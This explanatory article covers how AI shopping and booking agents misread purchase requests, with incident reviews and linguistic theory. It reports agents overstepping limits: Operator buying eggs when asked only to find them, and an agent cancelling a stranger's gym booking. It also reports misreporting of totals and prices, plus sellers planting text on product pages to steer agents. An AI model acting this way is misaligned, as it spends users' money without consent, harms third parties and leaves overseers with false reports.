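# Silent assumptions and literal readings: how AI agents interpret shopping and booking instructions

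## What are the two ways an agent can misread a purchase request?

A shopping agent is an AI system that searches shops, fills a basket and pays on someone's behalf. A booking agent does the same for hotel rooms, flights or restaurant tables. Both usually run on a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and both start from a request in ordinary language. The person making the request is called the principal. The agent spends the principal's money, and the principal bears the consequences of its choices.

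To act on a purchase request, an agent must turn it into terms that a shop's website accepts (a product, a quantity, a delivery slot), search one or more shops, compare the offers, fill the basket and go through the checkout. How much of this the principal sees depends on the service. In November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its personal agents, known as dots, pay for things. According to *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), OpenAI's running list of product changes, the user reviews the merchant, the items, the total and the card, then authorises the payment with a face or fingerprint scan. This is a confirmation step, and in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that the company's goal is for agents to have more control eventually.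 When the principal checks less, more depends on how the agent interpreted the request.

### One request, six gaps

"Order the cheapest eggs for Sunday" is a good instruction between two people who share a kitchen, but it lacks at least six details that an agent needs to place the order.

| Left open | Possible readings | Where the answer might be |
|---|---|---|
| Pack size | Six, twelve or thirty; cheapest per box or cheapest per egg | Past orders, a recipe, a guest list |
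| Type | Any hen's eggs, free-range only, organic only | Past orders |
| Shop | The usual one, or any shop that delivers | Account history |
| Which Sunday | This one or the next; delivery on the day or before it | The calendar, perhaps |
| Fees | Lowest listed price, or lowest amount paid in the end | The shop's checkout page |
| Payment | Pay now, or fill the basket and wait | A standing permission, if one exists |

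*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that people tend to omit what seems obvious to them, even when a listener could reasonably take the request in several ways. So the principal has not been careless. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) calls a request underspecified when its wording and the available context together fail to settle which actions the user wants. It distinguishes this from ambiguity, which is a property of the language itself. Because context counts, the sentence about Sunday leaves nearly everything in the table open if it comes from a new customer, but little if it comes from someone who has bought the same dozen free-range eggs every week for a year.

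An instruction is underspecified, in the sense used here, only if it leaves open a choice that the principal cares about. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three cases in which a detail is missing. The principal may be indifferent, as most people are about the colour of an egg's shell, and then any reasonable choice satisfies him. He may have a definite answer that he has not given, such as needing two dozen. Or he may not have decided yet. For example, he will know whether free-range eggs are worth another dollar once he sees both prices.

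### Adding too much: the silent assumption

Suppose the principal is making brunch for ten. He needs 24 eggs and only buys free-range. The agent orders a dozen eggs from caged hens at his usual supermarket for $3.40, books a Sunday morning delivery, pays, and reports that the eggs are on their way. Each choice is sensible on its own, since a dozen is a common pack size, the supermarket is his usual one, and caged eggs were the cheapest there. He doesn't learn that he has too few eggs, and the wrong kind, until he opens the bag, with guests due at eleven.

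The agent has made silent assumptions, filling gaps with its own choices without telling him. This counts as a failure only if at least one choice is wrong on a point he cares about, meaning that the missing fact would have changed the purchase. The agent's assumption about quantity fails this test because it would have bought 24 eggs if it had known about them. Its choice of shell colour is not a failure, since learning that he has no view on colour would not have changed the order. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agents handle everyday tasks, gives a travel example in which an agent draws up an itinerary that assumes the user has access to a car. The user relies on public transport and books the accommodation before discovering the assumption.

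The test works less well when the principal has not made up his mind, because there is then no fact for the agent to miss. In that case, the closest workable test is whether he would have picked something else if the agent had shown him the alternatives.

If the guess is right, he gets the purchase he wanted and the agent's silence does him no harm. Much of an assistant's usefulness comes from correct silent assumptions, since most users don't want to approve details like a shell colour. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, says the model should generally assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person wants, and should avoid trivial questions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* likewise says agents are expected to fill in details on their own while controlling the side effects of their actions.

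There is disagreement about what counts as an error. She and her co-authors class an action as misaligned if the agent chose one reading without grounds, even if the action fits a possible reading. In their example, a user tells an agent to "handle" some requests for payment, and the agent pays overdue tickets, though it could also have rejected the requests or asked what to do. That standard suits the safeguard they have in mind, which must block or allow an action before anyone knows how it turns out. Applied strictly to groceries, it would stop the agent at most rows of the table. For judging a completed order of eggs, it seems more reasonable to ask whether the guess was wrong and whether that mattered.

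Still, one lucky guess is weak evidence that the agent's habit is sound. An agent that always buys a dozen reports success whether or not a dozen is right that week. A completed order doesn't show that the agent understood the request, either. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests agents on deliberately incomplete tasks. Leaving constraints missing or ambiguous barely reduced how often agents finished, but compliance with the intended constraints fell by 73 percentage points.

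### Adding too little: the literal reading

An agent that takes the request literally sorts the eggs in every shop by price and finds a box of six for $1.79 at a shop across town, which charges $6.95 to deliver on Sunday. The total price, meaning everything the principal must pay for what he needs, including unavoidable fees, is $8.74, or about $1.46 an egg. His usual supermarket could have added a dozen eggs to a delivery already due that weekend for $3.40, with no further fee. The box from across town has the lowest listed price and comes on Sunday, but it is a ridiculous purchase because people who ask for the cheapest eggs are trying to spend less money.

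A literal reading satisfies the wording of a request and adds nothing from context or purpose. It becomes a failure when it defeats the plain point of the request, so that the principal would reject the result even though it meets every condition he stated. If the order breaks a stated condition, the agent has instead failed to follow instructions. If the principal is content with the result, the reading was rigid but nothing went wrong.

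*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) presents test scenarios built around requirements that users expect but never state. In one, a user asks for "Do Not Disturb" on a phone during a medical appointment. Silencing everything does what the user asked, but emergency contacts may still need to get through. The paper describes the naive interpretation in such cases as "incomplete rather than wrong", which also fits the eggs.

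A milder version of the problem is whether to compare eggs by price per box or price per egg. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University tested eight language models in a simulated shop. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the agents chose the lowest unit price less often when the instruction was vague and looking at product details carried an artificial cost. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the shopper. Someone who lives alone and wants two eggs may prefer the smallest box, even at a higher price per egg.

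The two failures can overlap. An agent that ranks eggs by listed price instead of total price has made a choice without telling anyone, which could also be called a silent assumption, and some cases will remain a matter of taste. But the failures usually differ in where the agent could have found the missing information. In the brunch case, the agent could not have inferred that there would be ten people unless a calendar or message mentioned it, so it filled the gap with something the principal never told it. In the delivery case, almost any human listener would understand that a person asking for the cheapest eggs does not want to spend seven dollars on delivery. (Pragmatics, the study of how meaning goes beyond wording, covers how listeners do this.) The agent failed to account for something the principal had every right to take for granted.

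The failures are opposites in this sense, and crude remedies for one tend to produce the other. An agent told to assume nothing will tend to choose the box from across town, while one told to use its common sense will make more decisions itself, including some wrong ones that it doesn't mention. Both failures can also occur in a single order. If the principal who receives the $8.74 box was the one expecting ten guests, the agent has ignored the obvious purpose of "cheapest" and has also wrongly settled on six eggs without saying so.

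### What the agent can do at a gap

An agent that notices a gap has four courses open to it.

The agent can look the answer up. Past orders show what type of eggs the principal buys, and the checkout page shows the delivery fee. This takes none of his time, but past orders only show his habits, and a brunch for ten is unusual for him. The agent also can't look up what he hasn't decided yet.

The agent can ask a clarifying question about the gap before it acts. "How many eggs do you need?" can bring out a fact that may exist only in his head, and a question that compares two prices can also help him decide about free-range. But asking delays the purchase and takes up his attention. An agent giving advice can avoid asking by covering several possibilities. When a parent wanted to limit a child's tablet use, Song and colleagues found that Claude asked about the device, while GPT gave instructions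 for several devices without asking. This approach mostly doesn't work for purchases, because an agent can't reasonably buy every box of eggs he might have meant.

An agent can state an assumption and proceed. In the *Model Spec*, a user asks for a business trip to London, flights and hotel included, and the model lists what it intends to book, adding, "I'll assume you prefer non-stop." The user can correct this in a few seconds before paying. After payment, the value of having stated the assumption depends on whether the shop allows cancellations. OpenAI has since revised the *Model Spec*, but the main changes of August 18, 2026, concern other matters, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

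An agent can also silently fill in a default, the value it uses when the instruction gives none. Ram and colleagues contrast this with asking a clarifying question, where the agent takes the initiative but leaves the content of the request to the user. Filling in a default shapes the request without the agent appearing to take any initiative, so the user tends not to notice.

A confirmation step lets the user catch some of these silent choices, but only those that appear on the screen. OpenAI says that users of ChatGPT Wallet review the merchant, items, total and card. A user who reads these carefully would spot the $8.74, and probably the six eggs. The delivery date is not on OpenAI's list, so he could miss an order for the wrong Sunday unless the shop's own page shows the date.

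### Errors that look similar

Purchases can also go wrong in ways that have little to do with interpretation. The simplest is breaking an explicit limit. If the principal had written "under five dollars", the $8.74 order would raise no subtle question about what he meant. The same is true when an agent acts without authority. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *HINTBench*, a collection of 596 agent runs for testing whether other models can spot the unsafe ones, give the example of a user who asks an agent to compare hotels and finds that it has booked one. The request lets the agent decide which hotels to compare and on what grounds, but not whether to book one.

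Inventing facts is a different error. In another example from Wang and colleagues, a tool returns a hotel price of $120 and the agent tells the user $90, so the agent had the information but misreported it. Landymore (2026) describes a similar error in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*. An investor received 72 eggs although his shopping list had no line for eggs, so the agent had no missing detail to fill in.

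Some experimental evidence suggests that gap-filling (guessing at what someone wants) and invention (making up facts) are separate faults, though it comes from research tasks rather than shopping. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed or blurred details in research questions and gave both versions to three agents that search the web and write reports: DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4 with search tools. With the vaguer questions, the reports met the original need substantially less well. But the share of citations that supported the claims attached to them did not change significantly in DR Tulu and GPT-5.4, the two agents where the researchers could measure it.

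Finally, a seller may manipulate the agent, for example by planting text on a product page that tells any language model reading it to choose that product. The *Model Spec* treats text from web pages as information with no authority to give orders unless someone with that authority has delegated it, and *HINTBench* excludes such attacks to study errors that arise without them. A seller can also profit from a misreading without planting anything. In drip pricing, a shop shows a low first price and adds charges later, so an agent that ranks eggs by listed price will pick the shop with the largest hidden fee if its first price is a cent lower.

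## What errors have been reported from real purchases and bookings?

The best-documented wrong purchase by an AI agent was also an order of eggs. In February 2025, the columnist Geoffrey Fowler tested Operator, an early OpenAI agent that operated its own web browser while the user watched. OpenAI offered it as a preview to subscribers of its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Fowler describes what happened in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025).

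### Operator and the $31.43 eggs

Fowler gave Operator his address and told it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs" that he could get delivered. To search, the agent needed his logins for grocery delivery services. Those logins also gave it access to the credit cards he had saved there, which he didn't think about at the time. Operator first found a dozen eggs for $5.99 on Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it moved on to Instacart. He left his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase on Instacart.

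| Item on the bill | Amount |
|---|---|
| A dozen large white eggs | $13.19 |
| Delivery fee | $7.99 |
| Service fees | $4.00 |
| Tip | $3.00 |
| Priority fee | $3.00 |
| Bag fee | $0.25 |
| Total | $31.43 |

The eggs make up only 42% of the bill, and even without the charges they cost more than twice the Mercato price. Four Mercato cartons would have met the minimum order and given Fowler 48 eggs for $23.96, plus any delivery charge.

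After the purchase, Operator reported a total of $19.68 in its own window. Fowler thinks Instacart's checkout screen probably obscured some of the fees, but that can't be the whole explanation, because no combination of the items on the bill adds up to $19.68.

OpenAI required Operator to ask the user to confirm any significant or irreversible action, including a purchase. The company told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. OpenAI was examining "why Operator occasionally doesn't send confirmations", and had begun to tighten the confirmation requirements and improve how Operator detects ambiguous situations in which it should ask the user.

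This case has the strongest evidence of any here. Fowler gave the instruction himself and quotes it in his report, he received a card alert and the delivered carton, and OpenAI admitted the fault. The NZ Herald reprinted his column, but that isn't independent confirmation. Fowler was away from the screen when the agent paid and could reconstruct only some of its steps, so nobody outside OpenAI can say why it went ahead. Operator was also an early preview, so its error is poor evidence about the agents that use ChatGPT Wallet today.

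The main error was exceeding authority, since Fowler asked the agent to find eggs and it bought them. *Incident 1028* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, describes the error the same way, stating that he had requested a price comparison and authorised no transaction. There is some case for the agent's reading, because a person who hands over an address and grocery account logins looks ready to order, and a friend who says "find me a cheap flight" sometimes wants it booked too.

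But another of Fowler's tests counts against that defence. He told Operator to go into his account with Comcast, his internet provider, and "see if you can find me a less-expensive plan". Operator had his login for that account too, but it reported an offer without changing his plan. So the same agent could treat "find" as a request for information.

In the Comcast test, Operator missed a minus sign and reported that a plan cost $13 a month when it actually cost $13 less than Fowler's current plan. Fowler was paying $68, so the price made him suspicious, and he found the error by looking at the agent's browser window. When he asked for the full price with taxes and fees, Operator got it right. It also found in the fine print that the price would rise by $16 after an introductory period, which more than cancels the saving. Fowler caught the error before changing anything, so it cost him nothing.

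This and the false total of $19.68 were plain errors, meaning mistakes in reading, calculating or reporting that have nothing to do with what the user meant.

The tip and the priority fee are harder to classify. Fowler's request didn't specify a tip or a delivery speed, and Operator spent extra on both, though paying for faster delivery fits poorly with a request for the cheapest eggs. If Fowler had authorised the purchase, these would be clear examples of silent assumptions.

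### The 72 eggs

In November 2026, Matt Smith of Rebellionaire, an equity firm, accidentally ordered 72 eggs after giving his agent a photo of a shopping list. According to Landymore, the agent put four cartons of 18 pasture-raised eggs in the cart, and Smith checked out without noticing them. Smith paid for the order himself, so the mistake cannot have come from the agent misreading "find" as an instruction to buy.

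When Smith asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had no good answer and could find no note about why it chose four cartons. It then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in his photo of the list. Smith pointed out that eggs weren't on the list, and the agent conceded that it had added them for no reason. These replies do little to establish the cause, since the agent offered the misreading as a guess and dropped it as soon as he objected. The missing note may be the most informative part, because it suggests that the agent kept records of its choices but had none for this one.

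The evidence is a screenshot that Smith, the person affected, posted on X. A firsthand account is stronger than hearsay, but Landymore's article doesn't name the agent or its maker, and it includes no price or company response.

Plain error is the best label for this order, since the list left nothing for the agent to guess. The order could count as a silent assumption if the agent had learned that Smith buys eggs regularly and had taken the list to be incomplete, but nothing in the exchange suggests this, and the agent didn't give this explanation when Smith pressed it. Smith called the order a hallucination, the usual word for things that a language model makes up.

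### The gym waiting list

An AI agent's gym booking in Australia caused a stranger to lose a place in a queue, though the user lost nothing. Andrew Bird had built the agent to book popular classes, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenClaw, software for running AI assistants. (Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5.) In *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, Bird writes that he had given the agent permission to book classes, and that it did so and "kept going".

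The agent found a way to book classes further ahead than the gym allowed. An account quoted in Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) puts this at several weeks, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports months. Bird was fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It discovered that the booking system would let it cancel other people's reservations, and it tested this by successfully canceling the reservation of the person in first place. Removing one person would move Bird only from fourth to third, not to the top. When he told the agent to reverse the cancellation, it reported that it couldn't.

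According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, Cam Wilson and Rhiannon Hobbins of the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, broke the story in August 2026. Sigmalive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot* dates the events to April and reports that Bird declined a BBC interview and deleted his own post without explaining why. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* lists two underlying reports, Bird's post and the ABC's story. The other coverage largely retells them. This case is better attested than the 72 eggs because it has a named user and was reported by a national broadcaster, but the details seem to come from Bird alone.

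The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government agency responsible for cyber security, responded a day after the ABC's report. ASD (2026) advised people to give agents only low-risk tasks and to have a human review and approve the agents' actions, particularly where other users may be affected. It classed the risk as specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves the objective but conflicts with what the user intended.

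That comes close to calling the incident a literal reading, as does Schneier's word "genie", after the folk-tale spirits that grant wishes exactly as worded, but the label doesn't fit very well. In the account Schneier quotes, Bird asked *if it was possible* to move him to the top. The most literal response would be "yes" or "no", which would leave the waiting list alone. The agent also described the cancellation as a test of what it could do, but Bird's question didn't require it to test that on a real person's booking.

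This error seems better described as exceeding authority than as reading an instruction too literally. Bird could let the agent make and cancel his own bookings, but he had no right to give up the stranger's place, so no reading of his words could have authorised the cancellation. In Axios's version, however, Bird asked the agent to move him up the list. If he did, it is more plausible that the agent took his instruction too literally.

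### The complaints about Instinct

Instinct is an assistant that people text on iMessage or WhatsApp and can connect to a credit card, a work account and a password manager. Two complaints about it resemble Fowler's case, but the evidence is thin. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) relays them from posts on X. In one, a user asked Instinct to look up the cancellation terms for a flight, and it cancelled the flight. In the other, a man in Los Angeles had to pay $200 after it booked a restaurant table without his authorisation.

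In the second case, the article's headline calls the $200 a no-show fee but its text calls it a cancellation fee, so it's unclear whether the man cancelled the booking once he learned of it. The article also paraphrases both requests, so a reader can't check what either user typed.

Both cases appear to involve an agent exceeding its authority, but the flight cancellation may have been an accident. The article reports an allegation that Instinct cancelled the flight while trying to display the terms, before it had shown the costs. If the airline's website shows those costs only after someone starts to cancel, the agent may have clicked one button too many while looking for them.

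### How the cases sort

| Incident | Best label | Where the label is open to dispute | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator buys eggs when asked to find them | Exceeded authority | The address and logins could suggest that Fowler wanted to order | Strong: first-hand report, and OpenAI admitted the fault |
| Operator adds a tip and a priority fee | Silent assumption | Fowler had not authorised any purchase, so the extras may just be part of the larger fault | Strong on the amounts, weak on the reasons |
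| Operator reports $19.68, and a plan for $13 | Plain error | Little dispute, though the checkout screen may share the blame for the first | Strong: first-hand report |
| 72 eggs | Plain error | Silent assumption, if the agent took the list to be incomplete | Limited: one screenshot from the user |
| Gym waiting list | Exceeded authority | Literal reading, if Bird told the agent to move him up | Moderate: the user's deleted post and the ABC's story |
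| Instinct cancels a flight | Exceeded authority | Plain error, if the agent was trying to reach the terms | Weak: a relayed post |
| Instinct books a restaurant | Exceeded authority | Depends on what the user typed | Weak: a relayed post |

The brunch and the $8.74 box illustrate two kinds of misreading that hardly appear in this table. No incident is clearly a literal reading, and the only silent assumption concerns a detail of a purchase that should not have happened at all. Agents may rarely misread requests in these ways, but it is at least as likely that news outlets rarely report it when they do.

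### What incident reports leave out

A handful of reports can establish that an error is possible, but not how common it is. Fowler's purchase shows that Operator's confirmation rule could fail, but nobody has published how many purchases Operator completed or how many it made without asking. OpenAI's "occasionally" implies that Fowler was not the only one, and is the closest thing to a rate in any of these accounts. Direct Message News goes further, saying that Instinct's failures "are not edge cases", but it bases this on three complaints, which can't establish how common the failures are without the total number of bookings. The third complaint came from a user whose account with Resy, a restaurant booking service, was temporarily suspended after the bot flooded it with reservation attempts.

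The number of entries in the AI Incident Database doesn't show how common these errors are, because the database groups similar cases as "variants" under the first one reported if they share its causes, harms and AI system. Another hundred unapproved purchases by Operator could therefore leave the number of entries unchanged. The number of reports attached to an entry is no better as a measure. The egg purchase has one report, even though two newspapers printed the same column about it. The database's categories are also too broad to separate the kinds of error discussed here. An automated classification puts the egg purchase under "lack of capability or robustness", which would cover both a misread price and a purchase that nobody wanted.

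Fowler quotes his request, but the gym and Instinct accounts paraphrase theirs. This matters in the gym case because "is it possible" and "move me up" lead to different labels. Even an exact quotation omits some of the information the agent had, such as earlier messages, saved preferences and the settings for what it could do without asking.

The largest gap in these reports is probably the errors that nobody noticed. Something prompted each of these users to look, such as an alert from a card company, four cartons of eggs at the door, or a $200 charge. Bird learned about the stranger on the waiting list only because his agent told him. Fowler checked the Comcast offer because $13 seemed absurdly low for an internet plan. If the agent had misread $55 as $52, he would have had little reason to open its browser window.

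Users get no such prompt when an agent's default looks sensible. The published cases therefore tend to be large, strange or expensive errors, and they probably underrepresent small, plausible ones. They also underrepresent successes. Operator booked Fowler a restaurant table in the same week, and his column mentions it in half a sentence. A fair count requires an experiment in which the researchers know beforehand which purchase is correct.

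## How do listeners work out what a request means?

Researchers can mark a purchase as correct only if they know what the request meant, and a request usually means more than its wording. In an example from Davies (2000), one person asks whether there is another pint of milk, and the other answers, "I'm going to the supermarket in five minutes." Any competent speaker of English concludes that the milk has run out and that more is on its way, although the second person says neither. Theories of pragmatics are attempts to explain how listeners reach such conclusions. They also give some idea of which conclusions an agent may draw from a short request, and which are only guesses.

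### Grice: what the speaker must have had in mind

The standard explanation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he argues that conversations are usually cooperative efforts in which people recognise some common purpose and expect each other's remarks to serve it. Under his cooperative principle, speakers contribute what that purpose requires at each stage of the conversation. Grice sorts the more specific rules, or maxims, into four categories and compares each to a kind of practical help.

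| Maxim | What a speaker should do | Grice's practical parallel | In a shopping request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Give as much information as the purpose needs, and no more | Hand over four screws when the job needs four | Mention the ten guests if they change the order |
| Quality | Avoid falsehoods and claims without evidence | Hand over sugar, not salt | Write "we're out of eggs" only if he believes it |
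| Relation | Be relevant | Don't hand a good book to someone mixing a cake | Expect "ten for brunch" to affect the number of eggs |
| Manner | Be clear, brief and orderly | Make clear what you are doing, and don't dawdle | Write "eggs", not a description of eggs |

The practical parallels apply well to agents because an agent's main contribution is a purchase. An agent that buys 12 eggs for a brunch that needs 24 makes the same mistake as a helper who hands over two screws when four are needed.

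An implicature is something a speaker conveys without saying it. According to Grice, the listener finds it by working out what the speaker must be thinking for his words to be cooperative. The speaker must also expect the listener to be able to do this. In one of Grice's examples, a driver says he is out of petrol and a passer-by replies, "There is a garage round the corner." The reply would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was closed, so he implies that it is open, or at least may be, and has petrol to sell.

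A listener follows the same steps to interpret "the cheapest eggs" as the eggs with the lowest total price. The request makes sense as a way to save money only if that price includes delivery, and the principal can leave this unsaid because he can expect anyone to see it.

Grice's account also limits what an agent can infer, because the listener must need the extra meaning to make sense of the words. Fowler's request to find the cheapest dozen eggs made complete sense as a request for information, so it didn't imply that Operator should buy them. The word "eggs" doesn't imply a dozen from caged hens either. An agent has to choose a number before it can order, but the principal's words make equal sense with six, twelve or twenty-four.

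The gym waiting list case is less clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* points out that someone who hears "Could you close the door?" usually closes the door rather than answering "yes". By the same convention, Bird's agent had some reason to treat his question about moving up the list as a request, though not as permission to take a stranger's place.

### Meanings a speaker can take back

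Speakers can cancel an implicature, meaning they can withdraw it without contradicting themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Some athletes smoke; indeed, all do." The word "some" normally suggests "not all", but the second half of the sentence removes that suggestion and leaves the first half true. Speakers can't cancel what they have actually said, so "Order a dozen eggs, but not twelve" contradicts itself.

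"Order the cheapest eggs, and never mind what delivery costs" is unusual but consistent, and perhaps comes from someone whose employer pays for delivery. An agent should therefore treat "lowest total price" as a strong presumption that later words or known facts can overturn. It can't treat "a dozen" as a presumption in this way. A few words from the user are enough to cancel an implicature, but if they come after the agent has paid, it may be too late to cancel the order.

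Some implicatures depend on the occasion, as with the garage, while others accompany a form of words almost anywhere, as with "some". The linguist Stephen Levinson built a theory of default interpretations around the second kind. He attributes them to three rules of thumb that speakers and listeners both take for granted, which Green, in a review of *Presumptive Meanings*, Levinson's book of 2000, quotes:

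- "What isn't said, isn't." If the shopping list reads "milk, butter, bread", the principal doesn't want eggs. The agent that added 72 of them to Matt Smith's order broke this rule.
- "What is simply described is stereotypically exemplified." The word "eggs" means fresh hen's eggs in their shells, not quail's eggs or a carton of liquid egg white.
- "What's said in an abnormal way, isn't normal." Someone who types "the white stuff I put in coffee" instead of "milk" may well want an oat drink.

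When these rules conflict, Levinson ranks the stereotype last, so an odd phrase or a pointed omission overrides it. A review on LINGUIST List connects his idea to 1960s experiments in which people coordinated their actions using only assumptions about what the other person would do.

Many of the defaults that agents use lack this shared expectation. An agent may choose twelve eggs, one adult or standard delivery simply because a website or the model's training supplies that default. It counts as part of what the principal meant only if he expected it too, because only then would he have spoken up if he wanted something else. Most people expect "eggs" to mean hen's eggs, but far fewer would expect it to mean a dozen eggs.

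Linguists disagree about whether default interpretations exist, and some treat the same meanings as ordinary inferences from context. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defaults in Semantics and Pragmatics*, experiments leave some room for automatic meanings but suggest that reasoning plays a larger role than theorists originally assumed. This favours agents that check the context before falling back on the stereotypical reading.

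### Relevance theory: stop at the first reading that works

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson reject default interpretations and do without Grice's maxims. *Relevance Theory* (Wilson and Sperber, 2004) holds that a remark is more relevant the more worthwhile conclusions the listener can draw from it and the less effort this takes. Speaking invites the listener to presume that the remark is worth the effort and is the most relevant one the speaker was able and willing to produce. The listener can then test interpretations in the order they come to mind and stop at the first one that meets his expectations.

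Suppose a housemate reads "Order the cheapest eggs for Sunday". She thinks of the eggs they always buy and of the coming Sunday, finds that the request makes sense that way, and stops without considering quail's eggs or a Sunday three weeks away. She is justified in stopping because the writer wanted her to understand him, so he had good reason to add a word if her first reading was likely to be wrong.

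That justification is weaker for an agent, because it depends on the writer predicting which reading the listener will think of first, which is easy with a housemate but hard with a language model. A model's first reading can be sensible for a typical customer and still be wrong for the customer who wrote the request. Wilson and Sperber accept that their procedure can end in a false hypothesis about what the speaker meant, and call it the best a rational listener can do. But they have in mind a speaker who chose the words for that listener.

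The phrase "able and willing" also points to a difference between relevance theory and Grice that could matter when an agent shops for someone. Suppose the agent asks for the principal's budget and he answers, "Just get something decent." In relevance theory, he may be implying that he would rather not name a figure. Wilson and Sperber argue that Grice's framework allows him to imply only that he is unable to, since refusing to give information the exchange requires would breach the cooperative principle. An agent that thinks he is unable might show him some prices and ask again, which would annoy him if he was unwilling.

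### Putting numbers on the inference

The Rational Speech Acts model turns these ideas into a calculation. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, set it out in three steps, where *w* is what the speaker has in mind, *u* is the utterance, and ∝ means "is proportional to":

- The literal listener, L₀, rules out whatever the words rule out: L₀(*w* | *u*) ∝ 1 if *u* is true of *w*, and 0 if not.
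- The speaker, S₁, tends to choose words that would lead this literal listener to the right answer: S₁(*u* | *w*) ∝ L₀(*w* | *u*)^β. The number β is the speaker's rationality, meaning how reliably he picks the best words.
- The pragmatic listener, L₁, reasons backwards from the words to the speaker by Bayes' rule: L₁(*w* | *u*) ∝ S₁(*u* | *w*) × P(*w*), where P(*w*) is the prior, or how likely *w* was before anyone spoke.

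Suppose the principal is equally likely to want organic eggs or any eggs at all, and can type "eggs" or "organic eggs". The rationality parameter is 1, and there is no penalty for extra words.

A literal listener who reads "eggs" assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two possibilities, that the principal wants organic eggs or that he would accept any. "Organic eggs" leaves only the first. A principal who wants organic chooses between the phrases in proportion to the probability each gives to organic, 0.5 and 1, so he types "eggs" one time in three. A principal who would accept any eggs always types "eggs", because "organic eggs" would misdescribe what he wants. When the pragmatic listener reads "eggs", she weighs ⅓ × 0.5 for organic against 1 × 0.5 for any. The absence of "organic" therefore raises the probability that he would accept any eggs from 0.5 to 0.75.

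If past orders put the prior for organic at 0.8, the answer depends on whether the principal expects the agent to know about those orders. If he does, he expects the agent to assign organic a probability of 0.8 on reading "eggs" alone, so when he wants organic eggs he leaves out "organic" more often, in 0.8/1.8 or 44% of cases. The agent then weighs 0.44 × 0.8 against 1 × 0.2, which gives a probability of 0.64 for organic. If he thinks the agent knows nothing about him, he still types "eggs" only a third of the time when he wants organic, and the probability is 0.57.

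Both figures are below 0.8 because a person who wanted organic eggs had some reason to say so. An agent that simply repeats the usual order ignores the evidence that the person didn't say "organic". Organic is still the better guess, but at 0.64 it would be wrong more than a third of the time.

### Does this reasoning help machines?

Fried, Andreas and Klein (2017), in *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions*, tested the idea on written directions. They trained one neural network to follow directions and another to produce them. The first generated several possible routes, and the second scored each route by how likely a person would be to describe it in those words. In one example, the instruction was to walk along a blue carpet past two objects. Without the scoring, the first network passed two objects and continued to a sofa. With the scoring, it stopped earlier,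 because someone who wanted it to reach the sofa would more naturally have written "go to the sofa".

The check raised accuracy by 0 to 11 percentage points, depending on the task. The largest gain was on routes of several sentences, but accuracy there still reached only 24.5%, up from 13.5%. Fried and colleagues also ran the method in reverse, choosing the directions that a listener would be most likely to follow correctly. This helped much more, raising people's success at following the directions by 12 to 46 points. In a task with geometric shapes, people succeeded 88% of the time with the machine's directions and 66% with directions written by other people.

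These were small recurrent networks, which large language models have since replaced, and the human tests used only 50 examples per task. But the pattern suggests that an agent may gain more from thinking about how the principal will read its questions and summaries than from thinking harder about his request.

Sumers and colleagues found that the benefit also depends on whether the speaker gives an instruction or a description. They analysed 2,772 messages from 99 participants who acted as guides to tourists picking mushrooms. A guide could instruct the tourist to take the spotted green mushroom, for example, or describe spots as worth +1. The tourist might then visit other patches with different mushrooms and no guide.

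When the mushroom named in an instruction is missing, a literal listener picks at random. The pragmatic listener infers what the guide values and uses that to choose in other patches. This raised the average reward per choice across all possible patches by 0.42 for instructions, but lowered it by 0.07 for descriptions. The loss seems to have come from the model's built-in assumption that guides would exaggerate when that would help the tourist. Because of this assumption, the model gave some weight to values other than the one stated, but participants nearly always told the truth.

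"Get the organic dozen from Hill Farm" is an instruction. If Hill Farm has sold out, an agent does better to infer that organic matters than to pick another box of eggs at random. "I only eat organic eggs" is a description that also applies to the next shop and other brands, and an agent that looks for a hidden meaning in it is likely to do worse than one that takes it literally. Taking a plain statement of preference at face value looks safer, although the mushroom game was very simple, and a pragmatic listener that expected truthful descriptions might have avoided the loss.

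### What actions add to words

Listeners learn from what people do as well as from what they say. In inverse planning, an observer infers someone's goal by asking which goal would make their actions a sensible plan. Suppose the principal has put a dozen bagels in the basket before typing "eggs". As an invented example, the agent starts with a 10% chance that the principal is expecting guests. If people with guests buy a dozen bagels half the time, and other people do so 5% of the time, the chance of guests rises to about 53%. The agent then has reason to question how many eggs are needed, but not enough evidence to buy 24 without asking.

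Sumers and colleagues note that different preferences can explain the same behaviour, which is a basic problem for methods that infer goals from actions alone. A principal who buys a lot of bagels might be feeding ten people on Sunday or freezing them for the month.

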